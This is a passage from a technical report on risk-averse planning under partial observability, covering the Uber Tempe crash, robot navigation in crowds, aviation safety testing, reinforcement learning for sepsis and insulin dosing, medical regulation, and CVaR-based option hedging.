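On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
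| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions when it predicted a path. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were, and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

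A correct belief update would have kept her movement separate from her classification. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than 3.5 metres sideways between the first laser detection and the first "bicycle" label. That movement is evidence that the object is crossing the road, whether it is a bicycle, a pedestrian or something unknown. In a particle filter, each particle could include a position, a velocity and a class, and a new label would change the particles' weights without erasing their velocities.

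A risk-averse objective would have made no difference while the software gave no probability to her entering the car's lane, because the CVaR of driving on was then no higher than its expected cost at any α. With a sound belief, a risk-neutral planner would have been enough. If needless braking costs 1 and killing someone costs 10,000, such a planner brakes once the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. The software's limits allowed braking of 7 metres per second squared, building up gradually. At 20 metres per second, a car braking within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that she would stay in the next lane. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

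The last 1.2 seconds are a better reason to consider severity. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have reduced that to about 18 miles per hour.

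A rule that counts only whether a collision occurs gives no reason to brake once one is unavoidable. A penalty that rises with impact speed would give even a risk-neutral planner a reason to brake. CVaR would have given the collision more weight relative to a false alarm, but only if Uber had let the planner make the trade-off instead of imposing a fixed delay.

The design relied on the operator in the driving seat, who was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and the Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was switched off during automated driving. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators, problems that no change to the planner's objective could have fixed.

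### When stopping is not safe

Uber added the one-second delay because a car that brakes for every doubtful object endangers the traffic behind it. An extreme form of such overcaution is the *freezing robot problem*, which Trautman and Krause described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense crowd, a planner may classify every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless manoeuvres.

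Suppose a robot has to pass ten people, and its model predicts a 3% chance of contact with each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one contact is 26%, so a 5% limit on the total risk rules out the crossing. Risk estimates can be this high partly because predictions become vaguer the further ahead they extend, until the places where people might be fill the space. A planner that accounts for future observations can reduce this effect, since the robot will see where people have gone before it reaches them.

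Trautman and Krause argued that in a sufficiently dense crowd, a robot has no free path even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. People get through because they make room for each other. If each of the ten people steps aside nine times out of ten, the chance of contact falls to 0.3% per person and 3% in total, which is low enough for the robot to go. They therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the crowd jointly. In 488 later test runs in a university cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner that didn't account for this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version that did. Relying on cooperation is dangerous when someone doesn't step aside, for example because they are looking at a phone.

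If STEP finds no acceptable path, it avoids freezing by gradually raising α, which makes it less cautious, until a path appears. A cell with a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2 scores 0.71 at α = 0.05, so with a limit of 0.5 the robot has to raise α to about 0.38 before it may enter. This is reasonable for a robot that will otherwise be lost, but it means the robot accepts the most risk when its surroundings are worst. The vehicle in Triest and colleagues' tests takes more risk when it is making little progress and less when it is driving fast.

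These remedies work only if the objective includes the harm that stopping can do. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests delayed the replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

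Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car and does little harm, but it causes problems when many cars do it at once. If 500 cars each have a 2% chance of needing help at a given moment, independently of one another, ten will be waiting on average, and more than 18 will be waiting less than 1% of the time. In a blackout, hundreds may need help at once. A planner that calculates the CVaR of one car's delay cannot detect this risk, because it comes from a single event affecting many cars. The operator has to simulate the whole fleet and its effect on other traffic, such as a fire engine stuck behind a waiting car.

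### One failure in a billion hours

Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, each type of system failure with catastrophic consequences should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This target covers equipment failures, not accidents in general, but it is a useful comparison for planners tested at α = 0.1 over a few hundred runs.

If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, a test without failures has to be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

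$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the following amounts of testing:

| Claim to be shown | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails on at most 10% of runs | 30 runs |
| Fails on at most 1% of runs | 300 runs |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers | 275 million miles |
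| At most one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The third row is a calculation from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to log the hours in the last row. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the count. By the same rule, STEP's 24 minutes in the lava tube rule out only rates above 7.5 failures per hour, and one collision-free lap of Triest and colleagues' course rules out only rates above about two collisions per kilometre.

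Aviation engineers therefore establish such rates for equipment partly by using independent parts and calculating the chance that all of them fail together. If three separate computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if 1% of those failures have a cause that affects all three, such as the same software error, the chance is about one in 100,000. A planner's mistaken belief is a shared failure of this kind, because copies of the same program will make the same mistake.

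Near-collisions are too rare to measure in ordinary traffic, so the ACAS X team simulated large numbers of encounters from a statistical model of US airspace and measured how often each collision avoidance system failed. If near-collisions would otherwise occur once in 10 million flight hours, a risk ratio of 0.048 reduces that to about once in 208 million. Air traffic control and the separation of flight paths have to provide the remaining safety. The result also depends on how accurately the model represents real encounters.

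Changing the risk measure does little to close the gap. As with the drone's rarest crashes, CVaR at α = 0.1 increases the weight of a one-in-a-billion accident only tenfold, so the decision still depends on the penalty the designer assigns to the accident. Lowering α to one in a billion would give the accident full weight, but the planner would then need billions of ordinary simulations to find even a few examples.

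## Can a treatment system be cautious about a patient it only partly sees?

The designers of ACAS X could test their planner on simulated encounters before any aircraft used it. Nobody has an equally trusted simulator for a patient in intensive care, and hospitals cannot experiment with potentially lethal doses. A treatment system therefore usually learns from records of what doctors did, and these records leave out much of the patient's state. A tumour may grow for years before anyone can feel it. An infection may have a source that doctors haven't found, and two patients with the same blood pressure may respond differently to the same drug.

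Tests can reveal some of what the system can't see about a patient, but they carry their own risks. A biopsy can bleed, a scan takes an unstable patient away from the ward, and a false alarm can lead doctors to treat a healthy person. A treatment can also work as a test. If a doctor gives fluid and the patient's blood pressure doesn't rise, the doctor learns something about the patient's heart and blood vessels.

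### When is a mammogram worth having?

Breast cancer screening fits the POMDP model well. *A POMDP Approach to Personalize Mammography Screening Decisions* (Ayer, Alagoz and Stout, 2012) treats a woman's disease stage as the hidden state, which can be no cancer, an early cancer that has not invaded surrounding tissue, or an invasive cancer. At each decision she either has a mammogram or waits. The observations are the test result and any lump she finds herself. The planner maximises her expected quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

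To see why past results matter, suppose that 0.5% of women with a certain age and family history have an undetected cancer. A mammogram finds 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. As with the fire detector, most alarms are false, and only about 4% of women with an abnormal result have cancer. A clear result lowers the belief from 0.5% to 0.11%. If 0.2% of these women develop a cancer each year, the belief takes about two years to return to 0.5%. For a woman with twice the yearly risk, it takes about one year. A schedule based on age alone would give both women the same interval.

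The policy that Ayer and colleagues found recommends a mammogram when the estimated probability that a woman has cancer exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with age, presumably because a slow cancer has less time to harm an older woman. In their model, the personalised schedules gave more quality-adjusted life years than existing guidelines, with fewer mammograms and false alarms. The model uses a woman's screening history in addition to her risk factors, and the history turns a general risk estimate into one specific to her. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Tailored breast cancer screening model developed* identifies this use of screening history as the new element.

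Later work added practical limits. *Analysis of Mammography Screening Policies under Resource Constraints* (Cevik, Ayer and colleagues, 2018) used a constrained POMDP for health systems that cannot offer every useful test. A 2010 conference paper, *Designing Risk-Tailored Breast Cancer Screening Policies Considering Imperfect Adherence*, considered women who miss appointments. The original model is risk-neutral, and its advantage over the guidelines comes entirely from tracking a belief about each patient's condition.

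### The AI Clinician

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to an infection, is much less orderly than screening, which involves one disease, one test and decisions months apart. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they have no settled rule for how much of each a patient needs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn one from hospital records. They developed their system on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals.

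The program divided each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, each treated as a state. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 actions in total. The reward was 100 for survival and -100 for death. The program counted how often patients moved from one group to another after each action, then solved the resulting MDP for the policy with the highest expected reward. As a precaution, it ignored moves that appeared fewer than five times in the records.

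Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their data showed only part of a patient's true condition and that a POMDP could describe the disease, but they used an ordinary MDP as an approximation. The AI Clinician therefore does not estimate anything missing from the 48 variables, and its recommendations do not depend on how a patient arrived in the current group. Two patients can be in the same group while one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

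To estimate how well the new policy would do, they used *weighted importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. In its simplest form, with $R_i$ the outcome of patient $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale where higher is better. The AI policy's figure is suspiciously high. Rewards shrink by 1% per step, so a patient who survives a full 72-hour record counts as $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or 84.3. A median of 84.5 implies that almost all the patients with any real weight in the estimate survived, although 16.4% of the patients in the test hospitals died.

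### When the sickest patients get the drug

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) explains how such estimates can go wrong. Sicker patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse because of how ill they already were. A program without data on severity may then estimate that early fluids are harmful.

Suppose that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but 200 are severely ill, which a doctor can tell at the bedside. A drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones:

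| Treatment | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 180 | 75 | 29% |
| No drug | 720 | 20 | 46 | 6% |

The drug helps everyone, but in the records it appears to make death almost five times as likely. A program that learned from this table would withhold the drug and predict that the death rate would fall from 12% to 6%, but it would actually rise to 14%. Giving the drug to everyone would have lowered it to about 11%.

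A risk-averse objective does not help. If death costs 1 and survival 0, the CVaR of a treatment is its apparent death rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. A small enough α can make the two options tie, but no α puts them in the right order. The error can also favour an aggressive treatment. If doctors withhold large amounts of fluid from patients with weak hearts, and the records don't show who has a weak heart, large amounts will look safe for everyone.

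The doctor's decision is evidence about the hidden state. In the example, learning that a doctor gave the drug raises the probability of a severe case from 20% to 69%. But this evidence disappears once the program makes the decisions, so the program would need another way to learn what the doctor saw.

Gottesman and colleagues also warn that a large database can contain very few patients who are useful for evaluating a policy. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, it agrees on all 18 decisions of a 72-hour stay in only 1.8% of cases. In a group of 3,855 patients, that leaves about 70. When they examined a sepsis policy on a group that size, the effective number of patients was a few dozen.

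Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that, in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation barely counts difficult cases in which the program would have acted differently from the doctor, so the program is hardly penalized for poor choices in them. The four-hour steps also hide information. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the summary may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug for no apparent reason.

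Jeter and colleagues found a case in which their own version of the system advised no treatment while a patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a single case from a different model, trained on far fewer patients. They also noted that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so it had not learned to do nothing. Both points are fair, but they explained the high score of the no-drug policy by saying that the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. In doing so, they conceded that the method can compare policies on different kinds of patients.

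They also reported that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, against an actual 22.5%. This match is weak evidence about any other policy, because a model built from the table above would also reproduce the overall death rate exactly and still be wrong about the drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was far from ready to recommend doses to patients.

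*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the same problem in an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients. The learning program had no data on glucose levels or whether a patient had diabetes. The usual evaluation methods rated the learned policy highly, but it did badly when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the simulator, where its actual performance could be measured.

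### The vasopressin study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when a patient already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor, should also get a second one, vasopressin. Their program makes this yes-or-no decision once an hour. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

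The learned rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. The study estimated that this whole result could be explained by an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46, which is not a large effect. For example, an attentive team might start vasopressin early and also find the source of the infection sooner, and the data did not record when the source was found.

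The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave equal weight to each part of the reward. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

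Kalimouttou and colleagues say their model would need randomised trials before bedside use, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce it in real clinical settings. Newer work still relies largely on past patient records. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used two of the same databases to train a model to choose steroid doses for sepsis in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. Information missing from the records still affects the evidence for all these systems.

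### Learning which treatments to avoid

Finding the best of 25 treatments from old records requires good estimates for all of them. It may be easier to recognise the ones that often end badly. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do, though death may be hours or days away.

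Their method gives death a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, with no discounting. The lowest achievable expected cost after treatment $a$ in state $s$ is then a probability:

$$D(s,a) = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, $F_D$ the probability of immediate death, and $M_D$ the probability of a later death by bad luck despite the best possible care. Fatemi and colleagues propose that a policy should choose a treatment with probability at most $1 - D(s,a)$, so doctors should use a treatment with an 80% risk no more than 20% of the time. This caution is loose, because it allows a treatment with a 20% risk up to 80% of the time even when a safer one is available.

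One neural network first compresses the patient's history into a summary, an important difference from the AI Clinician. The summary is not an explicit belief, but it can distinguish a patient who is recovering from one who is getting worse. A second network then estimates $D$, and a third estimates the chance of recovery as a check.

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, 1,881 of whom died, and kept 2,942 of the patients for testing. The system red-flags a patient when, for the median treatment, the estimated risk of death is at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, it had flagged 2.7% of the patients who died and 0.2% of those who survived. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of those who died and 0.5% of survivors, or about 92 of the 282 test patients who died and 13 of the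 2,660 who survived. Roughly one in eight patients with a lasting red flag therefore survived, so they were not at a dead end.

This makes the label "dead end" dangerous if taken literally. The system also counts the withdrawal of life support as a death, so some of its dead ends may be states in which doctors and families tended to stop treatment. If the flags led to more withdrawals, the resulting deaths would appear to confirm them. Fatemi and colleagues insist that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment.

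### Does CVaR give an earlier warning?

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) built a risk-averse version in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and the system raises a flag when the CVaR crosses a threshold. A penalty during training lowers the networks' estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. On the records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, the new system gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the old one.

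CVaR probably does not deserve the credit. The outcome is either death or survival, so with exact estimates the CVaR would again be the probability of death divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.1, a patient with a 5% risk scores 0.5, while patients with risks of 10% and 90% both score 1. CVaR therefore provides less information than the probability of death, because it treats all risks above α alike. In a preliminary test on a toy problem, Killian and colleagues set the alarm at 0.15 for the old method and at 0.5 for the CVaR version with α = 0.1. With exact estimates, these thresholds correspond to death risks of 15% and 5%, so the CVaR version would warn earlier. Lowering the old method's threshold would also make it warn earlier.

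The warnings also came earlier for patients who survived, by a similar margin. A better test is how well each system separates the two groups across all thresholds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Version | Without the pessimism penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome only | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Full distribution and CVaR | 0.774 | 0.791 |

The new system is clearly better than the original, but adding the penalty to the original achieves most of the improvement. The rest may come from training on full distributions, which can help a network learn even when the final score is an average. CVaR would be more useful if the cost distinguished between death, lasting kidney failure and a longer stay, because the tail would then contain outcomes of different severity.

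An early warning is useful only if it improves what doctors do. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical-care physicians each chose treatments for up to six difficult written cases. Each physician had one case without advice. In the others, they saw a single recommendation, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

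| Advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, but physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with options to avoid. Many improved a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it, but bad warnings were harder to correct. When the system wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. These results count against the idea that telling physicians what to avoid is a safe way to use an imperfect system, though the study used written cases, not real patients.

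### Insulin

Automatic insulin dosing is much further along than automatic sepsis treatment. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, while too little raises glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Going without insulin altogether can kill within days. The controller uses a sensor under the skin, whose readings lag blood glucose by some minutes. It has no measurement of how fast a meal is being digested or how exercise has changed the body's response, and insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it.

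In the 1990s, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia expressed this lopsided harm in a formula. For a glucose level $g$ in milligrams per decilitre, the cost is

$$c(g) = 10\,\Big[1.509\,\big((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\Big]^2$$

The cost is zero at about 112 and roughly 22 at both 50 and 250, so a fall of 62 from there is as bad as a rise of 138. Diabetes researchers call this a risk function, but in this report's terms it is a cost, because it scores a single reading rather than a distribution.

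Suppose that a full correction dose at bedtime brings glucose to 112 on 90% of nights and to 50 on the other 10%, when exercise has made the body more sensitive to insulin than usual. Half the dose brings it to 150 on most nights and 80 on the others. The expected cost is 2.3 for the full dose and 3.0 for half, so a risk-neutral planner gives the full dose even with this lopsided cost. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 22.5 for the full dose and 4.0 for half, so a risk-averse planner gives half. CVaR works as its supporters intend here, because the hidden state creates a small chance of serious harm and the smaller dose is only a little worse on average.

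Controllers on the market get a similar result from simple rules. Tandem's Control-IQ, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2019, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces background insulin when the prediction falls below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can give 60% of the calculated correction dose, at most once an hour. Giving only part of the dose leaves time to see how the body responds, and the fire drone takes a second reading for the same reason. Insulet's Omnipod 5 chooses doses by minimising a predicted penalty over the next hour, and Medtronic's pumps use a feedback formula with safety limits. Public descriptions of these products do not mention CVaR or any other explicit risk measure.

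The rules work well. In a six-month trial with 168 people, Control-IQ raised the share of time users spent in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while a comparison group stayed at 59%. Time with low glucose also fell. Iterated CVaR could easily do worse, because its pessimism would build up over 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes, and might leave the user with far too little insulin.

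### Whose worst outcome?

The bedtime example concerns the bad nights of one person. A hospital that sets a policy for many patients could mean two different things by the worst tenth: the worst 10% of outcomes, or the 10% of patients with the poorest prospects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are frail and that the hospital must choose between two treatments:

| | Deaths among 900 typical patients | Deaths among 100 frail patients | CVaR of outcomes, α = 0.1 | Death rate of the worst-off tenth |
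|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 18 | 30 | 48% | 30% |
| Treatment B | 36 | 15 | 51% | 15% |

Treatment A leads to fewer deaths in total and has the lower CVaR, but Treatment B is much better for frail patients. A planner that wants to protect the worst-off patients has to average the outcomes for each kind of patient before it calculates the tail risk. This is the same operation as averaging the cost over the belief, which removed the danger from the drone's calculations earlier. Here it is used to measure how the risk is shared among patients.

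If doctors can recognise the frail patients, there is no conflict, because they can give B to the frail and A to everyone else, with 33 deaths. If they can't, the hospital can protect the frail only by accepting more deaths overall. A harmless test for frailty would then save 15 lives per 1,000 patients compared with giving everyone A, more than either choice of tail can save.

Sivaraman and colleagues found this kind of uneven performance in a real system. In the records of 6,928 patients, their program's recommendations scored an average of 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. A hospital that looked only at the average would have adopted a system that may be worse than its doctors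 in the cases where they most need help.

### What regulators require

Jeter and colleagues call trial-and-error learning on real patients patently unethical. In the United States, a trial of a device that poses a significant risk needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board, and patients normally have to consent. Insulin researchers could do much of their early testing in simulation. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, with 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Sepsis researchers have no simulator with comparable FDA acceptance, which probably explains part of the difference in progress between the two fields.

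The FDA's rules also depend on who makes the decision. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An insulin pump that doses its wearer at night does not qualify for this exemption. The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval in advance for specified changes to a device's AI. A system that kept changing its own policy at the bedside would generally need a new review if the changes went beyond those approved.

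None of these rules requires a particular risk measure, and choosing a low α would not satisfy them. A manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended patients, and no choice of objective can make up for differences in illness severity that the data doesn't record. Clinician override is a separate requirement, because a cautious planner may still give a doctor no way to see why it recommends a dose, or too little time to refuse it.

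The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. Its makers must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep logs and allow a person to override or stop the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, which includes deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Meanwhile, makers of treatment systems still have to meet the EU's existing medical device rules.

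## Does caution in each trading agent make the market safe?

Prices change when trading programs act on their predictions, whereas a hospital's software does not change an infection by predicting its course. Much of what moves prices is also hidden. An exchange publishes many of the orders waiting in its queue, but not traders' plans or the unreleased part of a large order that is being submitted in small pieces. A program also cannot observe what the price would have been without its own orders.

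The market's *regime*, such as calm or turbulent, is also hidden but easier to infer. Suppose an index moves by more than 2% on one day in fifty in a calm market and one day in four in a turbulent one, and a program initially assigns a 5% probability to turbulence. One such move raises that probability to 40%, and a second raises it to 89% if the regime has not changed in between. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) proposes three ways to extract such estimates from past signals and pass them to a trading network.

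These estimates can go out of date. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) compares two hedging networks. One is built on a model in which uncertainty about volatility eventually disappears, and the other on a model in which some always remains. When volatility jumped, the first network's estimate moved to the new level more slowly, and its range of uncertainty stayed narrow. A risk-averse program with such a belief computes its CVaR as if the market were still calm.

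### Why limit losses and not prices?

As Pariente and Indelman point out, forbidding certain asset prices would be an unnatural way to limit a trader's losses. A trader cannot choose prices, and the same price can be good for one trader and bad for another. If a share falls from 100 to 90, a trader who owns 100 shares loses 1,000, while one who has borrowed and sold 100 shares gains 1,000. A designer could add the trader's wealth to the state and limit the chance of losing more than 1,000. This would be a VaR limit, which, unlike the CVaR of the return, ignores the size of larger losses.

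Pariente and Indelman define the return as the sum of percentage gains, so a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% counts as zero, even though it leaves only 75 of every 100 invested. The difference is negligible for ordinary daily moves and matters most in a crash, the kind of tail outcome that risk-averse methods are meant to guard against. Adding up gains and losses in money avoids the problem.

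### Deep hedging

A *call option* gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. A bank that has sold one loses money if the share rises, so it usually holds some shares as a hedge. In *delta hedging*, the standard method, the bank holds half a share if the option gains 0.50 when the share gains 1, and it adjusts its holding as this ratio changes. The textbook formula for the ratio assumes continuous trading without fees.

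Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, train a neural network to choose the holding instead. If $X$ is the payout on the option, $\delta_k$ the number of shares the bank holds on day $k$, $S_k$ the share price and $C$ the total trading fees, the bank's cost is

$$Z = X - \sum_k \delta_k\,(S_{k+1} - S_k) + C$$

Training minimises the CVaR of this cost over simulated price paths. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula lets the program adjust the network and the threshold $w$ together. The lowest CVaR it reaches is also the smallest premium that would make the deal acceptable to a bank with that degree of caution.

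Buehler and colleagues tested the method on a 30-day option to buy a share at its starting price of 100, without fees. The risk-neutral price was 1.69, while the method's price was 1.94 at α = 0.5 and 3.49 at α = 0.01. With the same premium of 1.69, the more cautious network had smaller extreme losses but a larger average error. A bank that insisted on α = 0.01 would have to charge about twice the risk-neutral price and would probably sell few options.

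Volatility in the test market changed over time. A real trader cannot see volatility directly, but the network received its true value as an input. Buehler and colleagues note that a trader could estimate it from the price of another instrument. The network did not receive its accumulated profit or loss, which a planner generally needs to minimise static CVaR.

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) includes that running total in the state. A trading desk also has to report its risk at several levels of α, and the original method needs a new network for each. The paper's method learns the whole distribution of profit and loss and applies the risk measure afterwards. In the paper's experiments, a distribution learned without any risk measure could guide planning under several measures chosen later.

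JP Morgan, where Buehler worked, has used data-driven hedging since 2018. According to *Quant of the year*, a Risk.net profile from its 2022 awards, machines by then quoted and hedged 70% of the bank's trading in one group of European index options, while human traders reviewed the instructions. That system used statistical regression, while the bank was still testing a deep network on *cliquets*, options whose terms reset on fixed dates. At first, the bank let the network trade only with another of the bank's own desks. *JP Morgan's deep hedging reaches cliquets* later reported that the network had gone live on European index cliquets.

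### Tests on real option prices

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) formulates hedging as a POMDP. The state includes the market's path, all the options that clients have bought and sold, and the desk's own shares. The agent sees only the index level and the combined delta of the clients' options. Chen and colleagues kept the input this small because the historical data contain few crises, and a network with more inputs might memorise them. Since the agent doesn't know how many shares it already holds, it can't predict exactly what its next trade will cost.

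They trained the agent on S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on 40-day periods from 2018 to 2023. The CVaR of the loss at α = 0.05 was:

| Market during the period | Delta hedging | Trained agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Calm and falling | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Calm and rising | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
| Volatile and rising | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
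| All periods | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The agent did better in falling markets because it usually kept a small bet against the index. This worked like insurance and reduced the average profit by 0.65 per period. A simple rule that always hedged 97% of the delta achieved almost half the agent's improvement in CVaR and slightly raised the average profit. The 40-day periods overlap and all come from one stretch of history. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling three-month blocks, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement of 2.5 ran from −2.1 to 8.1, so the agent may be no better than delta hedging.

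The result depended on the training data. The same agent did 1% worse than delta hedging after training in a simulated market with constant volatility, which has no crashes or turbulent periods.

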